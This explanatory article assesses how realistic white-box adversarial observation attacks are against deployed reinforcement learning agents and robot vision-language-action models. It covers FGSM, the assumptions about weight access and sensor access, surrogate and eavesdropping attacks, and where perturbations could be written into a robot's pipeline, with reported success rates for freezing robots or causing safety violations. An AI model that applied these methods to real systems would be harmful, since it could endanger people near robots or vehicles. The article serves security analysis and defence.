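# How realistic are white-box observation attacks on deployed reinforcement learning agents?

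## The attack and the assumptions behind it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions, guided by a numerical reward. Researchers have trained such programs, called agents, to play video games, control robots and steer cars. A white-box observation attack makes a trained agent fail by slightly altering the data it receives. The attack is called "white-box" because the attacker computes the alterations from the agent's neural network. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not have the network's parameters.

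Attacks of this kind have worked in simulation since 2017, often with changes too small for a person to notice. Whether anyone could carry one out against a particular robot, vehicle or software agent depends on what the attacker can read, what the attacker can change and how quickly. In most of the experiments, the attacker has these abilities by assumption.

### The agent and its loop

At each step t the environment is in some state, such as the positions and speeds of everything in it. The agent usually receives only part of this state as an observation xₜ, such as a camera image or a set of joint angles. The policy π maps the observation to an action aₜ, or to a probability for each available action. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network with weights θ. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward. The total reward over an episode, such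 as one game or one drive, is the return. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, a survey by Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), describes training as the search for the policy with the highest expected return, usually with later rewards given less weight.

The network rarely receives the raw sensor reading. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which introduced a training method called the deep Q-network (DQN), set a pattern that many later experiments copied. Its software converted each 210×160 colour frame of the game to grey, shrank it, cropped it to 84×84 pixels and stacked it with the three frames before it. A single frame does not show which way a ball is moving, but the network can infer motion from several, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The observation tensor is the array of numbers that the policy receives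 at one step, after all processing. Here it has 4 × 84 × 84 = 28,224 entries.

The attack adds a perturbation δₜ to that tensor:

- without the attack, aₜ ~ π(· | xₜ)
- under attack, aₜ ~ π(· | xₜ + δₜ), with every entry of δₜ between −ε and ε

The perturbation budget, ε, is the most by which the attacker may change any one input. The attacker changes only the inputs, so the environment follows the same rules and gives the same rewards. The perturbation can therefore lower the return only by changing what the agent does. *WMAttack* (2026) makes this point for agents that act through a learned model of their environment. If the policy picks the same action despite the perturbation, perturbing that step does not lower the return.

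If the action does change, the attack can also affect later decisions, because the agent makes its next decision from a worse position and with a different observation. Fooling an image classifier on one photograph doesn't affect the next one. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give an example from Pong, the table-tennis video game. A perturbation at step 25, when the ball was far from the paddle, had no effect on the reward. A small perturbation at step 84 switched the action from up to down, and the agent then missed the ball.

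### Computing the perturbation

The standard recipe is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, worked out for image classifiers. It is easiest to follow for a function that is just a weighted sum of its n inputs, g(x) = w·x. Adding a perturbation η changes the output by

w·η = w₁η₁ + w₂η₂ + … + wₙηₙ.

The attacker wants to make this sum as large as possible without changing any input by more than ε. Each term involves only one input, so the attacker can maximise each term separately, raising the input by ε if its weight is positive and lowering it by ε if its weight is negative. The resulting perturbation is η = ε · sign(w). It changes the output by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), which equals εmn if m is the average absolute value of the weights.

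The limit on each input stays the same however many inputs there are, but the effect on the output grows in proportion to their number, n. For the Atari tensor, with ε = 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, the output moves by about 28 times the size of an average weight, although no pixel changes by more than a thousandth of its range. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights were equally large, random steps of ±ε would typically move the output by εm√n, so the aligned perturbation would have √28,224 = 168 times the effect. A real network is not a weighted sum, so that ratio is only illustrative, but *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) reported that FGSM was "orders of magnitude more effective than random noise" against a trained agent.

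For a neural network, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the weights with a gradient. Let J(θ, x, y) be the loss, a measure of how far the network's output for input x is from the target y. Near x, a small perturbation changes the loss by roughly η·∇ₓJ, where ∇ₓJ lists how steeply the loss rises with each input. This is a weighted sum again, so the same argument gives

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

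The method takes little compute because one backward pass through the network yields the gradient. The attacker wants the weights θ because computing the exact gradient requires them. For logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, the formula gives the most damaging perturbation that the budget allows. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one such classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and the attack with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

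They also concluded more broadly that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. The attack evidently works, but this explanation for it is disputed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced how networks behave along the path from an image to its perturbed version, and found that the path crossed many separate linear regions, more than a path in a random direction does.

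### From image classifiers to policies

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) is the reference point for attacks on agents. FGSM requires a correct answer to push the network away from, but nobody labels the correct move in a video game. The paper therefore treats the policy's own top-ranked action as correct, which assumes that the policy plays well. DQN always picks the action with the highest estimated value, so its choice stays constant under tiny input changes and the gradient is zero almost everywhere. To get a usable gradient, Huang and colleagues converted the estimated values into probabilities when computing the attack, but didn't change how the agent chooses actions.

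In "Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies", Huang et al. (2017) attacked agents trained with three algorithms (DQN, TRPO and A3C) on four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders). The policies received four stacked 84×84 frames with brightness scaled from 0 to 1. For each pairing of game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random starting weights and kept at most three of the best. For some pairings, such as Seaquest with A3C, only one was good enough. They averaged each reported result over ten rollouts, or runs of the policy.

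In many cases ε = 0.001 cut the return by half or more. A change this small disappears when software rounds the image to the usual 8 bits per pixel, which is a problem for an attacker who has to deliver it through a camera. Policies trained with DQN were the most vulnerable. Huang and colleagues also tried limiting the total change, which lets the attacker change a few pixels by a lot, and this did the most damage for the same ε. In one Pong example, the best such perturbation drew a fake ball below the real one, which would look more like a trick than noise to a human player.

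In the next experiments, the attacker had no access to the target's weights. It instead trained a surrogate, its own policy for the same game, and used the surrogate's gradients to attack the target. In one version, the attacker knew the target's training algorithm and network architecture but not its random starting weights. In a harder version, it did not know the algorithm either. The attack weakened as the attacker knew less, but in most games even the harder version lowered the return significantly, especially at larger budgets. In both versions, the attacker could still train in the same simulator as the target and rewrite every observation.

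Ten rollouts of at most three policies is a small sample, and the size of the effect varied with the game and the algorithm, but the general finding has held up in later work. Behzadan and Munir had released *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (2017), also on DQN, slightly before Huang and colleagues released their paper. Huang and colleagues classed that study as interference with an agent's training and claimed to be the first to attack an agent that has finished learning.

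### Five assumptions

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. The one in these experiments looks like a single assumption ("a white-box adversary with budget ε"), but it contains five:

1. The attacker reads the policy's weights.
2. The attacker reads the current observation.
3. The attacker writes to the observation tensor.
4. The attacker does so in time, at every step.
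5. The attacker keeps every change within a small budget.

Any of these assumptions can fail while the others hold, and access to the weights is the clearest example. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), the attacker has no access to the victim's network. It uses recordings of the task done safely to train its own policy and its own model of the safety constraints, then uses both to search for perturbations. It still reads the current observation and delivers an altered one at every control step. Keeping the weights secret therefore removes one assumption and leaves the other four in place.

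The attacker needs to read the current observation because the gradient depends on the input. An attacker can avoid this by computing one perturbation in advance, called a universal perturbation, and adding it unchanged to every observation. Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, built such attacks for Atari agents. These attacks required the weights and a recorded episode beforehand, but no new calculation for each observation.

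Write access is the assumption that papers are least likely to mention. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, describes direct access to a model's input features as common and "often implicit" in this research. In a simulator, changing the input tensor takes very little code. On a robot, that tensor exists only inside the computer, after the lens, the sensor's electronics and any later processing. The tensor can also contain earlier readings. Three of the four frames in an Atari agent's input come from earlier steps, and Tekgul and colleagues point out that the agent may already have clean copies of them in memory.

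The fourth assumption is that the attacker can perturb observations quickly enough and at every step. Speed matters much more, because a perturbation that arrives after the policy has acted is useless. Lin and colleagues attacked only when the policy's most likely action was much more probable than its least likely one, reasoning that the choice of action matters at those moments. Across five Atari games, their attack did as much damage as attacking at every step, with a quarter as many perturbations.

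Unlike the other assumptions, the budget restricts the attacker. Goodfellow and colleagues justified it mainly by the precision of images. An 8-bit image discards any detail finer than 1/255 of its range, so they argued that a classifier should not respond to changes smaller than that. Other researchers use the budget to represent stealth, or to ensure that the change does not alter the correct answer. A real attacker need not stay within it. Carlini and colleagues call budgets of this kind "highly limited" as models of real threats, and defend them mainly because they are precise enough to measure progress against.

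The five assumptions can fail separately, but they are not necessarily independent. Somebody with administrator rights on a robot's onboard computer might find both the weights and the camera stream there, so multiplying five small probabilities together would understate the risk from such an intruder. Somebody who copied the weights from a developer's server could compute the gradient but would have no way to deliver the perturbation, and that alone would stop the attack as tested.

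### Two claims from one experiment

If the attack succeeds and the return collapses, someone might claim that an attacker could do the same to the deployed system, which is a claim about security. They might also claim that the policy is brittle, meaning that small changes in its input cause large changes in its behaviour, which is a claim about the policy alone.

The security claim and the brittleness claim need different evidence. The security claim is about the whole system, including its sensors, computers, networks and staff. It requires all five assumptions to be true of that system, or evidence that a weaker attacker also succeeds. The brittleness claim requires only that a harmful perturbation exists, even if nobody could deliver it. The "attacker" is then a search procedure, and access to the weights just makes the search efficient. Only the budget assumption still matters, because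 it defines what counts as a small change.

A deliberate search for failures finds some that ordinary testing misses. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure, so the system would almost certainly look the same as one that never fails. They apply the same reasoning to self-driving cars, whose worst-case behaviour is worth studying even if nobody expects an attacker to cause a crash.

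Papers use nearly the same threat model whether they aim to measure robustness or to describe a realistic attack. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) grants the attacker full access to the weights because it aims to understand the models' robustness and considers the worst case right for that purpose. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (2024), which concerns simulated battles, also assumes white-box access, but describes the attack as something that could happen in the field, with compromised battlefield sensors sending corrupted data. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls its white-box setting "widely adopted" and presents bounded changes to observations as a good match for interference with sensors at deployment. A compromised sensor would let an attacker alter observations, but it would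 not give access to the policy network, which the study of simulated battles assumes the attacker can read. It also would not reveal the global state or the victim agents' algorithms, which the attacker knows under the multi-agent study's definition of "white-box".

Security engineers have long held that a design should stay safe even if the enemy knows how it works (Kerckhoffs' principle), which is a good reason to assume a white-box attacker. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle to argue that a policy that withstands a white-box attack should also withstand attackers who know less. However, a policy that fails the white-box test may still withstand every attacker who lacks the weights.

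Carlini and colleagues think it is "almost certainly the case" that a model which fails against small bounded perturbations will also fail under more realistic threat models. If so, a failed test means that some practical attack probably exists, but it does not show what that attack is or how hard it would be to carry out.

### Paint on the road

In a sentence near the end of their paper, Huang and colleagues suggested that strategically placed paint on a road might confuse a car's lane-following policy, since other researchers had shown that perturbations can remain effective on real objects. Lin and colleagues repeated the idea in their paper on tactics, with paint on a traffic sign.

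*Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) makes the best-known objection, which is that attacks on observations assume the adversary can directly modify what the victim's sensors report, and "such low-level access is rarely possible". Other drivers can influence what a car's camera records, but they cannot add noise to arbitrary pixels or make a building disappear. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2019), the research paper behind the article, gives a similar example from finance. A trader can place orders that show up in a rival's market data, but cannot alter the record of anybody else's orders. Gleave and colleagues then attacked simulated robots purely through an opponent's behaviour.

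Paint answers part of this objection, since it needs no access to the car's computer. But it is a different attack from the one Huang and colleagues tested. They recomputed the perturbation at every step for the exact tensor the policy received, and spread it over all 28,224 entries. A painter chooses one pattern beforehand, and it has to work from every distance and angle and in whatever light the car meets it. The pattern covers only part of the image, and it probably has to be visible for the camera to register it. The second, third and fourth assumptions don't hold for a physical attack like this, and the fifth usually doesn't either. The collapse in Atari returns at ε = 0.001 is therefore poor evidence that paint would work.

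Researchers who run these attacks have conceded much of this. In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (2017), Lin, Liu and colleagues used white-box attacks to test a defence. They kept to Atari games because, they wrote, attacking at each time step "remains difficult" in the physical world. In 2025, *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* still objected that most existing attacks require real-time access to the agent, and studied fixed changes to the agent's surroundings instead.

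Gleave's judgement of "rarely" is hard to dispute for attackers who share a road or a market with the agent. It is less convincing for an intruder on the robot's internal network or a supplier who tampers with a sensor, and he does not count how often such attackers gain access. His objection also does not weaken the claim that agents are brittle. He recommends testing safety-critical policies with adversarial attacks, because average performance can hide a very poor worst case.

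Someone who has to judge a particular system can put the following questions to it:

1. Can an attacker obtain the policy's weights, and how much weaker is the attack without them?
2. Where between the sensor and the policy could anyone read the observation tensor or write to it?
3. Can the attacker have each perturbation ready before the policy acts?
4. Would someone with this much access bother with small perturbations, when cruder sabotage may be available?
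5. What could an attacker achieve who controls only some of the objects, signals or other agents around the system?
6. If no plausible attacker has the necessary access, what does a successful white-box attack still reveal about the policy?
7. Given those answers, which tests and defences are worth their cost?

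## Whether an attacker can learn the policy's weights, and what is lost without them

The simplest way for an attacker to get a policy's weights is to download them. Research groups and companies publish the weights of many vision-language-action models (VLAs), including OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0. These models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Nvidia has released weights for its GR00T robot models, and comma.ai distributes the driving model of openpilot, its driver-assistance system, with the software. Developers mostly train VLAs on recorded demonstrations instead of by reinforcement learning, but the models still map observations to actions, so the same attacks apply to them.

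Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FreezeVLA*, tested what an attacker can do with all the weights of such a model. They searched for a change to the camera image that would make the robot stop moving, whatever instruction it received. Their attack changed no pixel by more than 4/255 of its range, and it froze OpenVLA in 95.4% of cases, SpatialVLA in 73.3% and π0 in 59.8%. Random noise of the same size froze OpenVLA in 8.3% of cases and never froze the other two. Having the weights did not guarantee such high rates, since a standard gradient attack computed for a single instruction froze the three models in only 17.0%, 20.1% and 2.5% of cases.

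Other developers generally keep their trained policies private to prevent easy attacks, according to *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Pan and colleagues, 2019). How an attacker could still get the weights depends on where the policy runs. A robot that computes its own actions has to store the weights on board, and anyone who buys, borrows or steals the robot can try to copy them from its storage or memory. Encryption makes this harder, but weights copied from one robot can be used to attack every robot that runs the same version. Other robots send their camera images to a server, which sends back the actions. These robots don't contain the weights, so the attacker has to break into the server or get help from someone who runs it.

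An insider or a thief needs to copy the weights only once. If the developer later retrains the policy, the stolen copy will be out of date, but it will probably still resemble the new version more closely than anything the attacker could train from scratch. The attack experiments don't show how often people steal weights in these ways, because they assume the attacker already has access.

An attacker may not need all of the policy's weights. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *ADVLA*, assumed an attacker who could read OpenVLA's vision encoder, which converts the image into numerical features, and the layer that passes those features on, but not the language model or the part that produces actions. At each step the attack altered the image so that its features differed as much as possible from the true ones. With a budget of 4/255, OpenVLA's failure rate on simulated tasks rose from 23.5%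 to 90.7% after four gradient steps per image and to 100% after six, against about 25% with random noise. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) tested adversarial patches, which are small patterns placed in the camera's view, and found that a patch that disrupted the encoder's features did almost as much damage to OpenVLA as patches designed specifically for that model.

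OpenVLA's encoder combines two public vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, so an attacker can download models similar to it. Zhang and colleagues, however, used the encoder of the same model they attacked. An attacker who has only the public models may be targeting a policy that its developer has trained further.

### What private fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning means training a published model further on the developer's own data. It changes the weights and therefore the gradient. The weighted sum used earlier to explain the fast gradient sign method also shows how closely the attacker's copy has to match. Suppose the victim's weights are w and the attacker holds an older set, v. The attacker's perturbation is ε · sign(v), which changes the victim's output by

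ε(w₁·sign(v₁) + w₂·sign(v₂) + … + wₙ·sign(vₙ)).

Each input adds to the effect if w and v have the same sign there, and subtracts from it if the signs differ. If all the weights are equally large and a fraction p of the signs agree, the attack has 2p − 1 times the effect of a white-box attack. With 55% agreement, it has a tenth of the effect, which for the 28,224 entries of the Atari tensor is still about 17 times the typical effect of random noise. A real network is not a weighted sum, but the calculation shows how an attack with a poor copy can lose most of its effect and still have far more than noise does.

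How much agreement survives depends on how much of the model the developer retrains. At one extreme, the developer leaves the public model unchanged and trains only a small layer on top. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) tested this case with DINOv2 and other public vision models. It showed that a single altered image, computed from the public model alone, could disrupt both image classification and the labelling of image regions. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) compared fine-tuning methods and found that attacks computed on the original model worked better against models fine-tuned by adjusting only a few parameters than against fully fine-tuned ones.

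Experiments on VLAs show the same dependence, with very large differences between models. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Li and Xu, 2026) optimised patches on one suite of LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and tested them on three other suites. On those three, OpenVLA's success rate was between 53% and 73% without an attack, and all seven kinds of patch reduced it to 10% or less. π0 succeeded in 85% to 95% of the same tasks without an attack, and two of the three kinds of patch tested on it did much less damage. The third, from *VLA-Hijack* (2026), disrupts the model's perception of its own arm, and it reduced π0's success rate to between 8% and 40%. *VLA-Hijack* reported an average failure rate of 63.7% across 12 victim models, compared with about 18% to 21% for the earlier methods it tested.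 Weak transfer may therefore reflect a weak attack rather than a well-protected model.

Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, gave the attacker still less. Most VLAs start from a public vision-language model, which answers questions about images and has never controlled a robot. The attacker had only this ancestor and a public set of images with instructions. The patch covered 5% of the image at a random position. The average success rates on LIBERO were:

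| Victim | No attack | Patch of random noise | Patch computed on the ancestor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 68.8% | 49.0% | 33.2% |
| UniVLA | 93.1% | 67.6% | 46.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.6% | 94.6% | 93.6% |

More than half of the drop in OpenVLA's success rate came from covering part of the image, regardless of what the patch showed. The other 16 points came from reading the ancestor's weights, and it had to be the right ancestor. The success rate was 43.8% with patches computed on LLaVA-1.5, which shares OpenVLA's language model but has a different vision encoder. Patches computed on an unrelated model did no better than random noise.

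Pang and colleagues give two reasons why π0.5 resisted. Its training changed a large share of the ancestor's parameters, and it produces each movement by repeatedly refining a noisy first guess, which may smooth out the disturbance. They did not test these explanations separately, so a developer cannot yet conclude that heavy fine-tuning alone would protect a different model. They also did not test on physical robots.

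### Training a substitute

An attacker who has no related weights can train a substitute policy. Huang and colleagues trained substitutes in the same Atari games as their targets, and the resulting attacks were weaker than those using the target's own weights but usually still lowered its return. Training a substitute requires access to the game or, for a robot or a car, to a simulator that resembles the victim's training environment. The developer may well keep that simulator private too.

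Access to the policy's outputs is another way in. Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *When Alignment Fails*, call attacks of this kind the most realistic threat to deployed VLAs. Xiao and colleagues describe two ways to use such access. One is imitation. The attacker records observations together with the values the victim assigns to every possible action, trains a surrogate to reproduce those values, and computes perturbations from the surrogate's gradient. The other needs no surrogate. It raises one input slightly, then lowers it, and compares the results:

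∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ [L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h,

where L is the attacker's loss, h is a small step and eᵢ changes only input i. Each input needs two queries, so a full gradient for the Atari tensor takes 56,448. Xiao and colleagues reduce this number by sampling only some inputs and looking more closely around those that matter most. Both methods assume that the policy reports more than the action it chose, and the second also requires the attacker to submit observations of its own. An online service might allow that. A robot arm in a factory shows only its movements.

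*Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2019) tests how well an attacker can do by eavesdropping. Its example is a vehicle that sends camera images over a wireless network to a server and receives actions back on a separate channel. The attacker cannot query the agent or use its environment, and can only record some of the signals that pass between the two. The attacker uses these recordings to train a model on a related task, on the theory that any network that has learned to pick out a game's ball and paddle will have gradients similar to the victim's. The paper tests this on four Atari games, with agents trained by two common algorithms, DQN and PPO.

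| What the attacker sees | What its model learns to predict | Damage, compared with a surrogate trained in the same game |
|---|---|---|
| Frames and actions | The agent's next action | Comparable in all four games |
| Frames and rewards | The total of later rewards, with distant ones counting less | Generally needs a larger budget for similar damage |
| Frames only | The next frame | Generally weaker, but roughly equal in Breakout |
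| Frames, actions and rewards | Any of the above, and which moments matter most | With chosen moments, better than random timing but worse than the surrogate |

The attacker who saw only frames had no information about the agent's goal. The attacker's model did well in Breakout because almost everything that moves in that game follows from the agent's actions, so predicting the next frame largely means predicting what the agent will do. In Seaquest, fish swim past regardless of what the agent does, and the model also has to predict their movement.

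Inkawhich and colleagues also controlled for the effect of random noise, which many transfer studies don't do. Uniform random noise alone seriously hurt the performance of ordinary Atari agents, so the researchers used only agents trained to tolerate noise. The damage in their results therefore comes from the direction of the perturbation, not its presence alone.

Compared with a white-box attack, their attack removes only the need for the policy's weights. The eavesdropper must still rewrite every frame before the policy receives it, and must also listen for a long time. The models trained for 2.5 million iterations on recordings replaced in batches of 100,000, or roughly five million observations if each iteration used one group of 64. Rewards may not be available to record, since a trained policy no longer needs them.

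### An attack built from twenty recordings

In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues needed far less data. They attacked controllers trained to earn reward while keeping their safety cost, a count of violations such as speeding or leaving a corridor, below a limit. For each controller, the attacker had 20 recorded episodes of normal, safe operation and could train in an environment that matched the task. It never queried the controller or read its network.

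The attacker built three models:

- a safety constraint ĉ, trained to give −1 for situations in the safe recordings and +1 for situations that the attacker's own partly trained policy got into
- a surrogate policy π̂, trained to earn reward while avoiding what ĉ marks as unsafe
- a dynamics model f, trained on the recordings to predict the next observation from the current one and an action

At each control step, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ within the budget that maximises

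ĉ( f( x, π̂(x + δ) ) ).

The surrogate receives the false observation and picks an action. The dynamics model takes the true observation and predicts where that action would lead, and the constraint scores how much the result differs from the safe recordings. The search takes 25 small gradient steps, all inside the attacker's own models, and only the final perturbed observation goes to the victim. The attacker isn't told what counts as a violation, so it assumes that whatever is absent from the safe recordings is likely to be dangerous. This is a guess, since a careful driver also avoids many harmless places.

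Fan and colleagues tested the attack on two simulated cars, two simulated drones and MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with three budgets for each and 50 episodes per test. At the largest budgets, the mean safety cost per episode rose from almost nothing to between 55 and 257 on the car and drone tasks, and from 0.01 to 11.9 in MetaDrive. The MetaDrive return fell only from 256.5 to 246.7, so an operator who watched only task performance would have missed the violations. The attack did more damage than random perturbations in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and budget, and less in the other three.

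Their results also allow a direct estimate of what the weights are worth, because they ran the same attack with the victim's own gradients in place of the surrogate's. These are the mean safety costs per episode at ε = 0.10:

| Task | No attack | Uniform random noise | Attack without victim gradients | Attack with victim gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 0.7 | 39.1 | 96.8 | 100.7 |
| CarRun | 0.1 | 34.0 | 58.5 | 70.2 |
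| DroneCircle | 0.0 | 11.7 | 43.2 | 68.8 |
| DroneRun | 0.0 | 128.8 | 65.6 | 267.1 |

Without the victim's gradients, the attack lost 4% of its effect on CarCircle and 75% on DroneRun, where it did less harm than plain noise. The comparison is rough, since most figures come from 20 episodes and those in the fourth column from 50. The high costs under plain noise suggest that faulty sensors could endanger some of these controllers even without an attacker.

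An attacker can also use recordings of a different controller from the one being attacked. In 11 pairings of separately trained controllers, recordings of one worked about as well against the other as the other's own recordings did, with a median cost ratio of 1.03. A company that publishes demonstrations of a task may therefore expose controllers that it did not build. Some of the hardened controllers that Fan and colleagues tested withstood the attack much better, but they performed somewhat worse when not under attack.

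### The same attack on a small robot

Fan and colleagues then attacked a small wheeled robot as it drove around an indoor track. Each test segment lasted up to 300 steps. The score was the percentage of steps that broke a limit on speed or turning rate, and steps left undriven after the robot ran off the track counted as violations. These are the results at ε = 0.1:

| Attack | Segments that ended off the track | Mean cost |
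|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 | 9.0% |
| Uniform random noise | 0 of 5 | 8.0% |
| Constraint-based attack, surrogate's gradients | 17 of 19 | 65.2% |
| Constraint-based attack, victim's gradients | 5 of 5 | 81.9% |
| Largest change in action, surrogate's gradients | 4 of 10 | 34.7% |
| Largest change in action, victim's gradients | 5 of 5 | 83.9% |

The constraint-based attack lowered the victim's performance by 16.8 percentage points less without the victim's gradients. With so few segments, a gap at least that large would appear about a quarter of the time even if the gradients made no difference (p = 0.24). The experiment was therefore too small to tell whether the two versions are equally strong.

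The simpler attack pushes the robot's action as far as possible from what it would have been. With the victim's gradients, it did as well as the constraint-based attack, but without them its cost fell by 49 points (p = 0.005). A plausible reason is that two policies trained for the same task can differ in how they react to odd inputs but not in which actions lead to trouble. If so, an attacker who knows what is dangerous in the task can partly make up for not having the weights.

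Random noise caused no exits in five segments, but that is weak evidence on its own, since noise that forced an exit in 40% of segments would still cause none in five about 8% of the time. A second test at twice the budget makes it clear that the direction of the perturbation mattered on this robot. Noise again caused no exits in nine segments, while the attack using the victim's gradients forced the robot off the track in all nine.

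Fan and colleagues pooled the segments from four sessions over two days and did not alternate the conditions, so a change in battery charge or lighting could have affected some comparisons. Still, the constraint-based attack had the higher cost in all four same-session comparisons with other attacks through the surrogate. The study covers one robot on one track and leaves open how well the attack would transfer if the attacker's training environment differed from the real one.

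This test differs most from an outside attack in that it changed the policy's inputs directly. The robot's policy receives 130 numbers: 128 that a separate network extracts from the camera image, plus the forward speed and turning rate. Fan and colleagues altered these numbers and did not try to produce the same effect through the camera. The attacker's models also take the extracted numbers as input, so the attacker needs either recordings that contain them or the network that produces them. A bystander's video would not be enough. Someone who can read and rewrite these numbers already has access to the robot's software, perhaps on the same computer that holds the weights.

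### How much secrecy is worth

Keeping the weights secret protects some systems much more than others. Secrecy made little difference on CarCircle but a large one on DroneRun, and patches made using π0.5's public ancestor hardly affected π0.5. How close a substitute the attacker can get is a better guide to the risk than the label "black-box", which predicts little by itself. That closeness depends on whether the policy descends from a public model, how much the developer retrained it, and whether recordings or a good simulator of the task are available. A developer who relies on secrecy therefore has to consider these factors as well as protecting the weights file.

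An attacker with the weights can also test an attack in advance by running the policy on its own computer, discarding perturbations that fail and finding out how reliable the attack is. An attacker with a substitute learns less from such tests, because an attack that works on the substitute may fail on the target. On some CarRun controllers, Fan and colleagues' method failed to recover a usable constraint from the target's own recordings, although it succeeded with recordings of another controller. An attacker relying on the target's recordings might discover the problem only when the attack on the real robot failed, and by then the operator might have noticed the attempt.

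## Whether an attacker can rewrite what the policy sees

An attacker who has the weights, or a good substitute for them, still has to get the perturbation into the observation tensor. In the attack on the small wheeled robot, the researchers already controlled its software. Anyone else would have to break in somewhere between the scene and the policy, and where they break in determines how finely they can control the tensor.

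### From the scene to the tensor

*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used a TurtleBot3, a small research robot with a short path from sensor to policy. Its camera takes 640×480 colour images, which software shrinks to 84×84. Its lidar, which measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses, takes 360 readings in a full turn, and software passes on 36 of them. The policy therefore receives 21,168 colour values (3 × 84 × 84) and 36 distances. Falsifying any of the 324 lidar readings that the software drops has no effect.

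Larger machines have more stages. A cable or a network carries the image from the sensor to a computer, an image processor corrects its colour and brightness, and messaging software passes it from one program to another. An attacker could write at any of these points:

| Where the attacker writes | Who could write there | How precisely | What later stages may remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| The light, laser pulses, sound or radio waves that reach the sensor | Anyone close enough to aim at it | Coarsely, in shapes or blocks | Detail finer than the sensor's resolution, and signals that its filters reject |
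| The cable from the image sensor to the computer | Someone who can open the machine | Every pixel | Detail lost in colour processing, compression and shrinking |
| The network between camera and computer | Someone who controls another device on that network | Every pixel, in whole grey levels | The same |
| Messages between the robot's programs | A program on the robot or, without authentication, a device on its network | Every value in the message | Detail lost in shrinking and rescaling |
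| The finished tensor in memory | A program with administrator rights on that computer | Every value, including fractions of a grey level | Almost nothing |

Most experiments in simulators write to the finished tensor, where control is most precise and access is hardest to get.

### What rounding removes

An 8-bit image stores each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so one grey level is 1/255, or about 0.0039, on a scale from 0 to 1. Huang and colleagues often halved an Atari agent's return with a budget of ε = 0.001, which is about a quarter of a grey level.

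The attack can raise a pixel at level 100 to 100.255 at most. If the software then stores the image in 8 bits, rounding to the nearest level returns the pixel to 100. The same happens to every other pixel, so the policy receives the original image. A change must be larger than half a level, or about 0.002 on a 0-to-1 scale, to survive the rounding.

An attacker who writes to the image before it shrinks can sometimes get round this. Suppose the software calculates each of the policy's inputs as the average of four source pixels and keeps the result in floating point, a number format that can hold fractions. Raising one of the four pixels by a single level gives

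(101 + 100 + 100 + 100) / 4 = 100.25.

When software averages source pixels, an attacker who changes them only by whole levels can still change the policy's input by a quarter of a level. That is 0.25/255, or about 0.00098, just under ε = 0.001. The TurtleBot's camera supplies about 44 source pixels for each pixel its policy receives, so averaging them would allow much finer steps. The method fails if the software picks one source pixel and ignores its neighbours. If the software averages and then rounds to 8 bits, rounding removes most quarter-level changes but turns some into whole-level changes.

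Many cameras also record more than 8 bits. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) concluded that a Tesla Model S probably had 12-bit cameras, and on such a camera ε = 0.001 is about four levels. The attacks on vision-language-action models use a budget of 4/255, which is four levels even in an 8-bit image. Rounding is therefore a good objection to the smallest Atari perturbations but not to many later attacks. Lossy video compression, which discards fine detail to save space, could still weaken the larger perturbations.

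### Signals sent into the sensor

An attacker outside the machine can try to send false signals into the sensor. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains that this works on lidar because the sensor receives real reflections and the attacker's laser pulses through the same physical channel and accepts both.

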